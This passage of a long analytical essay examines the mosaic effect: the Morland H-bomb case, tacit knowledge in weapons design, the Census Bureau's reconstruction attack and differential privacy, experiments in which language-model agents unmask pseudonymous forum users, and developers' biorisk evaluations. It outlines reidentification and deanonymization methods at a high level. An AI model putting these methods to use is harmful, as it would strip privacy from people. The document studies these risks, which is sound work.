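MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, argues that the lawsuit backfired by drawing attention to Morland's article and giving some of its inferences "de facto official confirmation". It also turned gathering information about weapon designs into a libertarian cause. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a mistakenly declassified weapons report on the public shelves of the Los Alamos library.

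A reader who knew of several possible designs might have given Morland's version a 25% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 3. If officials were ten times as likely to sue over a correct account as over a wrong one, news of the lawsuit would raise the odds to 10 to 3, a probability of about 77%, even if the reader had not opened the article.

Officials can avoid revealing which guesses are right by reacting the same way to right and wrong ones. They might have come close in this case, because the Atomic Energy Act covers "all data" about weapon design and so gave them grounds to object to an inaccurate account too. But Bethe's affidavit stated that the processes in the manuscript described the essential design and operation of such weapons. To win the injunction, the government had to argue that the article was accurate, which is what the magazine had asked it to check. If the government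 had said nothing, the magazine would have published the article, including anything new in it. Suing also disclosed information, and how much depended on how uncertain readers had been about the article's accuracy.

The managers at Livermore had foreseen the problem on a smaller scale. They isolated the three physicists to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions", but the isolation was imperfect. In the autumn of 1965 the physicists saw a secretary hurrying to collect seminar notices that had apparently been distributed before they were declassified, and concluded that the seminar's subject was important to the laboratory. Elsewhere in the log that Frank published, they observed that a colleague's casual remark was a clue only because they knew the colleague had the answers.

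### A design on paper is not a weapon

Both episodes produced documents, but the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that documents are not enough to build a weapon. They contrast tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and so copy. If weapon-making depends on tacit knowledge, and the people who hold it die without training successors, a later generation would have to reinvent much of the craft even if it had the textbooks. They argue that the world could uninvent nuclear weapons in this qualified sense.

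Their first evidence is that the Manhattan Project's founders badly underestimated the work. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct Los Alamos, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them doing engineering work that the physicists had expected to be simple. The Livermore experiment gave three physicists roughly the theoretical work that Oppenheimer had thought a handful of people could do, and its rules excluded much of what had occupied the rest of the Los Alamos staff.

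The second argument is based on how long other countries took to copy the bomb. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb that the Americans were about to test. Stalin made the work a top priority and had some of Europe's best physicists, but they took four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. These comparisons suggest that tacit knowledge mattered, but other factors could also explain the delays. The sociologists acknowledge in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that producing the nuclear material in a country devastated by war was a massive effort.

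Livermore's own early history is a clearer case. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, recounts that the laboratory opened in 1952 with access to all of Los Alamos's explicit knowledge, yet its first two tests failed. One test left the tower that had held the device standing, and observers from Los Alamos recorded the Livermore group trying to pull it down with a jeep. A lack of documents cannot explain these failures. Part of the explanation is that the Livermore group was ambitious and attempted weapons quite unlike those of Los Alamos.

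### The reply

Dennis accepts that tacit knowledge matters but disputes how much protection it gives. He argues that a programme without it will probably fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop. The Soviet and British cases fit his view as well as they fit the one he disputes, because both countries built bombs.

He adds that tacit knowledge does not always stay tacit. The polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built much of that skill into machines that laboratories can buy and train their staff to use. A skill that once limited who could use a technology may therefore later come with the equipment. Learning to operate the equipment can still take longer than a buyer hopes. Iraq bought key equipment for its nuclear programme but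 needed time to learn to use it.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that their research does not rule out that people prepared to take short cuts could put together a crude device reasonably quickly. Their argument is strongest for sophisticated, reliable weapons, for which designers at Los Alamos and Livermore told them that even the best computer programs did not replace human judgement.

All these accounts consider how long a weapons programme takes. Warren feared that the article would save other countries time. Dennis expects a lack of tacit knowledge to slow them down, which he values because it gives analysts and policymakers a chance to notice a programme and respond. South Africa's programme was small and covert and took some of the short cuts that MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind, but American intelligence knew about it and could follow it in reasonable detail.

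## Computers that combine scattered data: the 2010 census and language-model experiments

The Livermore physicists spent about three person-years designing a bomb from library materials. When the scattered pieces are numbers, a computer can combine them much faster. Researchers at the US Census Bureau measured how much a computer could recover from the Bureau's own tables. The 2010 census counted 308,745,538 people. The Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics about them, although federal law requires it to keep individual answers confidential.

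To protect the answers, the Bureau first swapped some household records between locations, so that a neighbourhood's figures might include a family living elsewhere. It then added the records up into tables, some for single census blocks, which can have as few as one resident. It was much stricter when it released individual records, limiting them to a 10% sample and to areas with at least 100,000 people. The looser rules for tables made sense only if tables reveal less than the records behind them. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. All of them were Bureau employees or contractors during the work, and John Abowd was its chief scientist.

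### A block with three residents

A hypothetical census block shows how someone can rebuild individual records from published tables. It has three residents, whose ages are whole numbers from 0 to 110, and the agency publishes four facts about them.

| Published fact | Sets of three ages that still fit |
|---|---|
| Three residents, two female and one male | 234,136 |
| The median age is 40 | 2,911 |
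| The mean age is 38 | 35 |
| The mean age of the female residents is 25 | 1 |

The middle resident is 40, the median age. The mean is 38, so the three ages add up to 114 and the youngest and oldest add up to 74, which leaves 35 possible pairs. The two female residents' ages add up to 50, so the male must be 64. That makes him the oldest, so the youngest is 10. The block contains a girl of 10, a woman of 40 and a man of 64, although the agency never published the girl's age or the man's.

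The experiment's tables contained counts instead of means and medians, but the principle was the same. One table counted each block's residents by sex and 23 age bands, and another counted young people by single year of age. Together they gave the exact number of males and females in 38 narrower bands. Other tables divided residents by race and ethnicity. Abowd and colleagues took 34 of the 180 published sets of tables, wrote every statistic as a sum over unknown individual records, and used commercial optimisation software to find records that fitted.

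Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions would fit the tables, each attaching different identities to the records. Abowd and colleagues responded by calculating, for each block, the largest share of records that could differ between any two reconstructions that fit. The share was zero in 70% of inhabited blocks, meaning that only one reconstruction fit. Those blocks were home to 97 million people, about 31% of the population. An outsider could also identify these blocks, because the calculation uses only published tables.

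An earlier run using 32 tables exactly solved the blocks of 82.9 million people. Adding two tables with extra detail on race raised that total by 14.3 million. Few claims about the mosaic effect include such a precise measure of what another publication adds.

### From records to names

The researchers then compared the rebuilt records with the confidential answers from before swapping. They found that 91.9% matched when ages were compared in bands, but only 46.6% matched on exact age. Most block tables gave ages in bands, so the software had to pick a year within each.

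The rebuilt records had no names, so an attacker would need another file listing names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. The attacker could then look for people whose block, sex and age matched a rebuilt record, and would learn their race and ethnicity as the census had recorded them. The researchers tried this with commercial files that the Bureau had bought between 2009 and 2011. They attempted 166.1 million matches and confirmed 68.5 million, or 41.2%. With a best-case file, in which the identities, blocks, sexes and ages came from the census itself, they confirmed 208.5 million of 267.8 million, or 77.9%. No outsider had a file that good, but the commercial files were poor, and the researchers say better ones existed by 2020.

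### The guessing objection

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, asked how many records would have matched by luck in an earlier version of these results, in which 46.48% of rebuilt records matched on exact age. They simulated 10,000 blocks with realistic sizes and ages, then drew random combinations of age and sex. Somebody on the block had the same age and sex 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block would be right in 77.8% of cases. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's 46.48%.

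They concluded that the method did little better than "a roll of the dice" and that an intruder could not tell which inferences were true. Ruggles later added that a private investigator would give up after realising that most of the data were wrong.

Abowd and colleagues object that the simulation lets one resident match any number of guesses, whereas their own procedure removes each record once it has matched. Even under that procedure, with the commercial files, assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block was right 45.9% of the time, compared with 41.2% for the reconstruction. Francis (2022) argues in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* that such guesses are not an attack, since census data are supposed to allow them.

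The researchers accept that. If 19 of a block's 20 residents are White, anyone who guesses that a particular resident is White will usually be right, even if that resident never filled in the form. The guess is wrong for the twentieth resident, and a reader can learn her race from the tables only because she answered the census. The researchers therefore looked separately at people who differed from the majority on their block, were the only resident of their sex and age band, and lived in a block with a single solution.

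| Source of the race and ethnicity | Correct matches, everyone | Correct matches, most exposed people |
|---|---|---|
| The Bureau's confidential swapped records | 48.5% | 96.4% |
| Records rebuilt from published tables | 41.2% | 95.4% |
| Most common race and ethnicity on the block | 45.9% | 3.3% |
| Random guess in proportion to the block's residents | 39.9% | 20.9% |

The percentages are shares of attempted matches with the commercial files. Among the most exposed people, the attack attempted 587,000 matches and got 560,000 right, less than 0.2% of the population. With the best-case file, it correctly matched 2.3 million of the country's 3.4 million most exposed people. The 95% accuracy applies only to the 2.4 million for whom the attack produced a match, although the paper's summary could give the impression that it covers all 3.4 million.

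Ruggles and Van Riper were right that a national match rate could not demonstrate a threat unless it was compared with guessing. Their conclusion that intruders "pose no realistic threat" doesn't follow, because an average can hide a minority for whom guessing fails. Their own simulation suggested such a minority in blocks with fewer than ten people, where random guessing got age and sex right only 2.6% of the time. In those blocks, the Bureau's method matched just over 20% on age, sex, race and ethnicity together.

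They also argue that the information is too minor to attract an attacker, since a person's age, sex and race are often available from voter or property records. Abowd and colleagues respond that race stands in for more sensitive facts in other census tables, such as whether a child is adopted or a household has more people than its lease allows. This is plausible, but Abowd and colleagues did not reconstruct those more sensitive facts.

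### Adding up privacy losses

For the 2020 census, the Bureau adopted differential privacy, a mathematical standard that limits how much any one person's answer can affect the published statistics. The Bureau adds random noise to the statistics, and a number called ε (epsilon) measures how strong the privacy protection is. A smaller ε means more noise and stronger protection.

The definition compares two databases, *D* and *D′*, that differ in a single person's record. A publishing procedure *M* satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any such pair and any set of possible outputs *S*,

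Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

In other words, the publication can multiply a reader's odds between the two versions of the person's record by at most e^ε. If ε is 0.1, a reader who starts out thinking one version is 10% likely can end at no more than 10.9%. This limit holds whatever else the reader knows. An agency that uses this standard therefore doesn't have to determine what the adversary already knows, which the judges in the secrecy cases could not do.

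The basic composition theorem limits the total loss from several publications. If an agency makes *k* releases with losses of ε₁, ε₂ and so on up to ε*ₖ*, and draws fresh noise for each, the whole collection has a loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε*ₖ*. Because the noise is independent, the probabilities of the outputs multiply, so the limits on the likelihood ratios multiply too, and e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁+ε₂). Ten releases at 0.1 each can raise the 10% suspicion to 23%, and a hundred can raise it to near certainty.

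In the simplest case, an agency publishes the same count repeatedly. At an ε of 0.1, a standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14, which hides whether a block has three residents or ten. If the agency publishes that count a hundred times with fresh noise, a reader can average the results and cut the standard deviation to 1.4. The hundred releases together therefore protect the count less than any one of them does alone. To keep its privacy promise, the agency must set a total ε in advance and count the ε used for every table toward that limit.

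For the 2020 census, the Bureau set a privacy-loss budget of 19.61 in June 2021 for the tables used to redraw voting districts, with 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for data on housing. It divided this budget among tables and levels of geography. In October 2022 it approved settings for a larger set of tables. Those tables added to the privacy loss, so the total for the census is higher than 19.61.

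A budget of 17.14 is large. Taken literally, it permits a likelihood ratio of about 28 million, leaving aside a tiny probability of failure that the Bureau's version of the standard allows. The formal guarantee is therefore weak in the worst case, and attacking the system gives better evidence of protection. Abowd and colleagues applied the 2020 method to the 2010 answers and repeated their attack with the commercial files. Accuracy for the most exposed people fell from 95.4% to 21.7%, about the same as a random guess in proportion to the block's residents. When they instead swapped half of all households, accuracy was still 76.4%.

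This protection makes the figures less accurate, especially for small places. The Commerce Department banned added noise in June 2026, according to MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), leaving the Bureau to publish coarser statistics or withhold some. The administration cited public confidence in the data. Abowd, who has left the Bureau, told reporters that coarsening was "guaranteed to reduce the level of detail drastically". In August, Bureau officials conceded that the ban would make it impossible to publish some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026).

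### Why hazards have no epsilon

AI developers are in roughly the same position as the Bureau under the ban. They can be vague or withhold information, but they can hardly add random errors to a safety report. Vagueness protects less than it seems to when several publishers are vague in different ways. The 2010 age tables used coarse bands, but combining two tables with different bands could give finer bands than the main table contained.

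A privacy budget can't be calculated for AI disclosures, although it would be an attractive model because it covers the whole collection. Its measure, ε, limits the ratio between the probabilities of a published result before and after one person's record in a database changes. A system card has no such database, and its authors don't draw their sentences from a known probability distribution.

Harm also adds up differently. Privacy losses add up to the same limit for every reader, but the harm from publishing one piece of a dangerous task depends on how many of the other pieces are already public, so no fixed value for that piece's harm could always be right.

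Clues to the combination lock could be measured in bits, the unit of information theory. A clue that halves the number of possible combinations is worth one bit. This works because the possible combinations are all known, whereas nobody has a list of all possible ways to carry out a dangerous project. The fact that removes the most difficulty may also be only a sentence long. A developer could still use its judgement to set a cumulative limit on its disclosures, but it couldn't prove that the limit keeps the total danger below a given level.

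### Language models as readers

The census attack needed tables that somebody could turn into equations. Publications about AI hazards are mostly prose, and until recently only people could combine facts scattered across prose. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) reported an early sign that this was changing. They trained a language model on documents that gave only the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones, and the model could then state that the city was Paris. They found this ability unreliable, particularly in smaller models.

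In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models could identify the person behind an online account from their writing. They started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of each person's posts and let it search the web. The agent named 226 of the 338 people correctly and 25 incorrectly.

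Recall, the share of the people sought whom the system correctly identified, was 67% in this case. Precision, the share of its guesses that were correct, was 90%. A system that may decline to guess can usually improve its precision by accepting lower recall.

| Experiment | People sought | Searched among | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | The open web | 67% | 90% |
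| Redacted interviews with scientists | 33 | The open web | 27% | 82% (judged by hand) |
| LinkedIn profiles and Hacker News accounts | 987 | About 89,000 accounts | 45.1% | 99% |
| Reddit users in different film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 accounts | 2.8% | 99% |
| Reddit users before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 | 10,000 accounts | About a third | 99% |

For the last three experiments, the researchers used a fixed sequence of steps instead of an autonomous agent. One model summarised each account, a search shortlisted similar accounts, and a model then compared the candidates and gave a confidence level. In the LinkedIn experiment, an older method that compared lists of attributes such as cities and employers had 0.1% recall at 99% precision. The search step alone reached 4.4%, and having a model reason about the shortlist raised recall to 45.1%.

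The film experiment comes closest to measuring the mosaic effect directly. Its profiles contained only opinions about films, and each person's opinions were split between two sets of forums. At 90% precision, the system identified 3.1% of people who had mentioned just one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Film opinions that individually reveal little about who wrote them can come close to identifying the person when ten are combined.

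The agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct identification of a Hacker News user. Lermen and colleagues argue that the models lower the cost of identifying people, not that they notice anything a skilled investigator would miss. Pseudonymous users have relied on the fact that unmasking them takes hours of skilled work, which few people would pay for.

The same reasoning applies to hazards, up to a point. People making mosaic arguments used to assume a patient, well-funded reader, such as a foreign intelligence service, but a cheap model lets anyone do some of the patient searching this requires. It makes a reader more likely to find published but obscure pieces, such as a remark deep inside a long system card. It helps much less with unpublished pieces, including tacit knowledge.

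The results probably exaggerate how many careful people a system would find because, as the researchers acknowledge, somebody who links a forum account to a LinkedIn profile is not trying to hide. In the main experiments, the researchers also searched only for people who had a match. They expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over to real attacks, but a real attacker would still have to allow for people with no match. For example, if only 100 of 1,000 searches are for people with a second account, and the system finds 45 of them and wrongly names someone in 1% of the other 900 searches, it makes nine errors and its precision is 83%.

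### When nobody has the answer key

All of these experiments except the one with scientists' interviews had answers that somebody could check. The Census Bureau held the original forms, and Lermen and colleagues had removed the links themselves, so accuracy could be measured. It also means that these were a particular kind of task, in which the right answer exists, is usually on a list of candidates, and looks right once found because the details agree.

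Someone who combines a dozen documents into a dangerous plan has no original to compare it with, and may discover a mistake only by trying the plan out. Errors also accumulate in a plan, whereas an identification is a single guess. If a plan has ten steps, and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole plan has only a 35% chance of being right. The Livermore physicists could submit their design to people who had built working weapons, which few readers of system cards can do. Software is an exception, because someone who rebuilds an exploit from a public notice can quickly test whether it works.

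The interview results were harder to assess because Lermen and colleagues had no list of the scientists' real names. Anthropic had published 125 partly redacted conversations with scientists about their use of AI. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, and the agent named 11. They checked the names by hand and judged nine correct, but acknowledged that they could not fully verify this.

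Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, used language models to estimate how often biology papers contain dual-use information, meaning information from legitimate research that others could misuse. Whether a paper contains such information is a matter of judgement. They collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a website where biologists share work before peer review. A keyword filter based on official control lists kept 2,361 of them. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then scored the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. It scored each paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. The researchers flagged a paper if its average on any criterion reached 3.

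The model flagged 232 papers, or 23.2% of the recent papers it checked, all of which had already passed the filter. This rate does not directly measure how many of the other 50,000 would be flagged. If it held for all 2,361, about 550 papers would qualify, or 1% of the collection. The researchers state that a flag shows that information is available, not that anybody could use it to cause harm.

To test for false alarms, the researchers added 500 biology papers that the filter had rejected and 500 random papers from another site, mostly outside biology. Both groups scored close to zero on average, so the scoring separates relevant papers from irrelevant ones, which is easier than telling a worrying paper from a harmless one on the same subject. The researchers also checked whether repeated runs agreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, GPT-4.1 scored between 0.33 and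 0.80. Only eight of the 17 criteria reached the level they considered good enough for exploratory work, and agreement was lowest on whether a paper described how to make or obtain something.

Even if repeated runs agreed, the scores could still be wrong, since a model can repeat the same mistake. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the filtered papers an average score of 0.19, while GPT-4.1 gave them 1.16. The study lacks the large set of human ratings needed to tell which model was more accurate. The paper also gives some criteria different names in different places, so it is not always clear what a score refers to.

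The models in this study read each abstract on its own. Several papers could each score 2 and together supply what a single paper scoring 5 would, and the screening would flag none of them. Checking for such combinations would take far more work, because 1,000 papers make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Lermen and colleagues avoided comparing every pair of accounts by first searching for accounts that resembled each other. That shortcut works better for finding pieces that corroborate each other than for finding complementary ones, which may have nothing in common except the task they serve.

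## Biological risk in the system cards of several developers

There are far fewer system cards than the thousands of biology papers that Sharma and colleagues screened, and outside analysts have already combined several of the cards by hand. Developers have said that some of their models may be able to help people make biological weapons, and a laboratory trial has tested how much such models help beginners.

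### What the developers declared

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which it had designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not claim to have shown that Opus 4 could do this. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI, quotes Anthropic's explanation that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

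OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, an assistant that could browse websites and run code. OpenAI treated the model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which its policy required stronger safeguards. The company wrote in the system card that this was a precaution, as it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

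Each company had reported that it could not rule out that its model had the ability, though a reader who saw only the headlines might have counted two discoveries. A cautious developer might make the same announcement even if its model lacked the ability, so these announcements are weaker evidence than a measured result would be.

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds. CB-1 covers significant help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and a model crosses it if the model could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

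In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it did not cross CB-2. It called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. It reached the same conclusions about CB-1 and CB-2 in July, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and in September, first for Claude Mythos 5.1 and then in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. In November it found that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, also fell short of CB-2.

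The findings in these five cards are not independent, since Anthropic based its September conclusion about Opus 5.5 partly on the model's similarity to Mythos 5.1, assessed three weeks earlier. Even the CB-1 classification remains precautionary. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes that threshold, and that it has "conservatively" treated earlier models as if they did.

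### What a card reports and what it leaves out

The Mythos 5.1 card describes three kinds of test. In the first, experts and non-experts try to plan an attack with the model's help, and experts rate the results. The second is an exercise on a beneficial problem that requires similar skills. In the third, automated tests give the model questions or longer tasks and score its answers.

Anthropic ran many of these tests on an earlier version of the model with the safeguards removed, because refusals would make the model look less capable than it is. The public cannot use that version. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations that want Mythos for biomedical or security research must apply. The cards therefore describe an ability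 that most readers cannot get access to by signing up.

The results are mostly ratings and scores. Experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped them on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (insights that few people in the world could offer). The biologists' median was 2 (the model saved an expert meaningful time). Of three chemistry experts, two compared it to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it 0. Three chemists are too few to show which experience was more typical.

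For the beneficial exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours on protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams included a specialist in plant disease, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model. The exercise had no control group working without the model, and with five teams, it could reveal only a large difference between specialists and generalists.

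Anthropic also reports that the model produced few new ideas, presented guesses as firm figures and made mistakes that users without expertise tended to carry forward. A malicious reader learns from these failures which of the model's answers to distrust, but finding the errors still takes expertise that the novice in the CB-1 definition lacks.

The card gives the experts' ratings of attack scenarios without describing the scenarios, so nobody can reconstruct a plan from it. Anthropic also redacted the public version of its broader assessment, the *Risk Report* (2026), which lists the scope of redaction among recent changes to company policy.

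### Epoch AI's comparison of eight developers

Ho and Berg examined whether the tests in these cards measure the risk of an amateur making a biological weapon. In June 2025 they reviewed the model cards of eight developers and recorded each test for which the developer gave at least a line or two about its method and results. They found biological tests from four of the developers and knew of no published information about whether the other four had done any.

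A test counted as a benchmark if it consisted of closed-ended questions that a computer could grade. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The most common benchmarks came from outside the companies, and models had reached the top of the scale on most of them. On the hardest, the Virology Capabilities Test, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

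A low score on such a test is reassuring, but Ho and Berg consider a high one ambiguous. Practical work is messier than a set of questions with known answers, and experts disagree about how much the two differ.

The other tests were harder to interpret because the companies disclosed so little. In one of Anthropic's trials for Opus 4, people planned how to acquire a weapon with or without the model. Those with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that score. Ho and Berg point out that this threshold would be 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and the system card did not give the range of possible scores.

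They accept that a developer might keep a grading scheme private because it reveals which abilities are dangerous. They doubt that this explains every omission, since the cards also left out harmless details such as the range of a score. They also point out that a company has a commercial reason to test lightly, because a finding of high risk leads to restrictions on its product.

Ho and Berg conclude that the tests do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They still think Anthropic was largely justified in applying ASL-3, because the evidence did not rule this out. Their review covers what the companies had published by mid-2025, and Anthropic's later cards fill some of the gaps. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), another table of eight developers' tests, recorded no chemical tests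 for the Anthropic model current that November. Anthropic's 2026 cards do include ratings by chemists.

### Scoring three reports against a checklist

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed STREAM, a checklist for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological ability. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available.

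The checklist has 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. Two of the researchers usually scored each test separately, and all three then settled disagreements and invited the companies to object. All three had also helped write the checklist, which appeared after the reports, so they were comparing the reports with a later ideal and interpreting that ideal themselves. They acknowledge that reasonable people might score some items differently.

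Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, including eight that were fully met. No report met the remaining seven. Individual tests met fewer criteria than these totals suggest, because each company reported details that the others left out.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks as a share of biological tests (Ho and Berg) | About 40% | About 50% | About 80% |
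| Criteria at least partly met by the best-documented test (Reed and colleagues) | 11 of 23 | 11 of 20 | 5 of 19 |
| A detail the company included | A threshold for each benchmark | An explanation of how it had changed one test's format | Confidence intervals on the virology test |
| A detail the company left out | An example from a private set of questions | The effect of using an easier format for the virology test | The scores of human experts |

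Reed and colleagues then filled in two of the missing details from other publications, as the mosaic argument predicts a careful reader will do.

Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so its chart showed improvement but gave no idea of how good the model was. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts from the papers that had introduced the tests. The model had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. (On the virology test, the experts had answered a harder version, so that comparison flatters the model.)

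In the second example, OpenAI reported that two successive models both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggested that the newer one had not improved. OpenAI had used a format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later used a harder format that required the models to identify every correct answer. The newer model scored 44% and the older one 35%, an improvement that the easier format had concealed.

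Both cases are real mosaics, because one document contained the model's score and another contained the fact needed to interpret it. Anyone able to read a chart could combine them, so omitting the experts' scores hid very little from a diligent reader, though it could mislead someone reading quickly. Together, the documents show how capable a model is, but not how to use that capability for harm.

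### Which omissions protect anyone

Like Ho and Berg, Reed and colleagues had to guess why companies left things out. They looked closely at three of the criteria that no report met.

The first asks for an example question. A developer may fear that a question will reveal something sensitive, or that future models will learn the answer from their training data. Reed and colleagues reply that a developer can remove the sensitive part, such as the name of a pathogen, and that publishing one question spoils a test much less than publishing the whole test.

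Another covers how the testers drew out the model's abilities, for example through the wording of their requests or the tools they gave it. The security reason is more convincing here, because such details could help an attacker get better results from a model. Companies may also want to keep them from competitors. Reed and colleagues suggest showing the details to an independent party who can confirm publicly that the testers did their work well.

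The third question is what results would have changed the company's conclusion. The answer seems unlikely to help anybody build a weapon. A company may withhold it to keep its discretion, and Reed and colleagues accept that an overall judgement can be better than a rigid rule. They still want developers to publish an indicative set of results that would signal greater danger. Anthropic had published a threshold for each benchmark but had not explained how it combined the results into a verdict.

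That gap was still open in November 2026, when the blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the CB-2 threshold but complained that nobody outside the company knew what higher number would have crossed it. The omission has lasted through more than a year of increasingly long cards, so it is probably deliberate, and the need to keep weapons information secret does not explain it well.

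### How actionable the combined picture is

These publications supply strong attention information. Several developers have said they cannot rule out dangerous help from their models, and models outscore experts on written tests. But much of this agreement has a common source, SecureBio's virology test. All three reports that Reed and colleagues examined used versions of it, and Anthropic was still using it in September 2026. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with the biological filters off, and found that the model exceeded every expert score on SecureBio's question-based tests, while results on longer tasks were less conclusive. If high scores on such questions are a poor guide to how much practical help a model can give, all these findings overstate the danger.

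The cards themselves contain less targeting information because each developer mainly tests its own models. Ho and Berg complain that, outside the public benchmarks, readers rarely learn how one company's model performs on another company's test. Their complaint is fair as a concern about oversight, but the gap also makes it harder for a malicious reader to choose among models.

Comparisons by outsiders can fill that gap. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes an index that combines several benchmarks into a single score for each model. Officials can use it to follow a trend without reading dozens of cards, but a ranked list of names is also the closest thing in this literature to targeting information. The list would be a poor guide to misuse, since a score based on answers to questions does not measure practical help and a developer can change its safeguards at any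 time. Still, a publisher can often convey the trend without the names. Ho and Berg mention evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation RAND, two of which did not name the models tested. Omitting names works only if the remaining details, such as release dates and exact scores, don't reveal them. The omission also prevents the public from holding a particular developer to account.

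The cards contain almost no execution information, and more cards of the same kind would not add any. One expert's rating of 2 and a benchmark score of 58% both measure ability. A reader who collects a hundred such results knows more about the models but still has none of the questions, answers or scenarios behind the numbers. In the earlier calculation, the cards raise the chance of finding one piece, the fact that a tool may help, without changing the chances of finding the others.

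The tool could then supply some of those pieces itself. This is the main way a vague warning could lead to harm, and how much it matters depends on how much the tool really helps.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

AI can attack software directly, as SecureBio points out, but biological harm requires someone to obtain materials and work with equipment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with such work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and attempted five tasks that stand in for steps in producing a virus.

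The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The models included the three families whose reports Reed and colleagues had scored, so the trial was a practical test of what those reports had measured on paper. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

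The main measure, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal.

With so few successes, the trial can't exclude a large effect in either direction. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a ratio of about 2.1, which is within that interval. They calculate that, with success this rare, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

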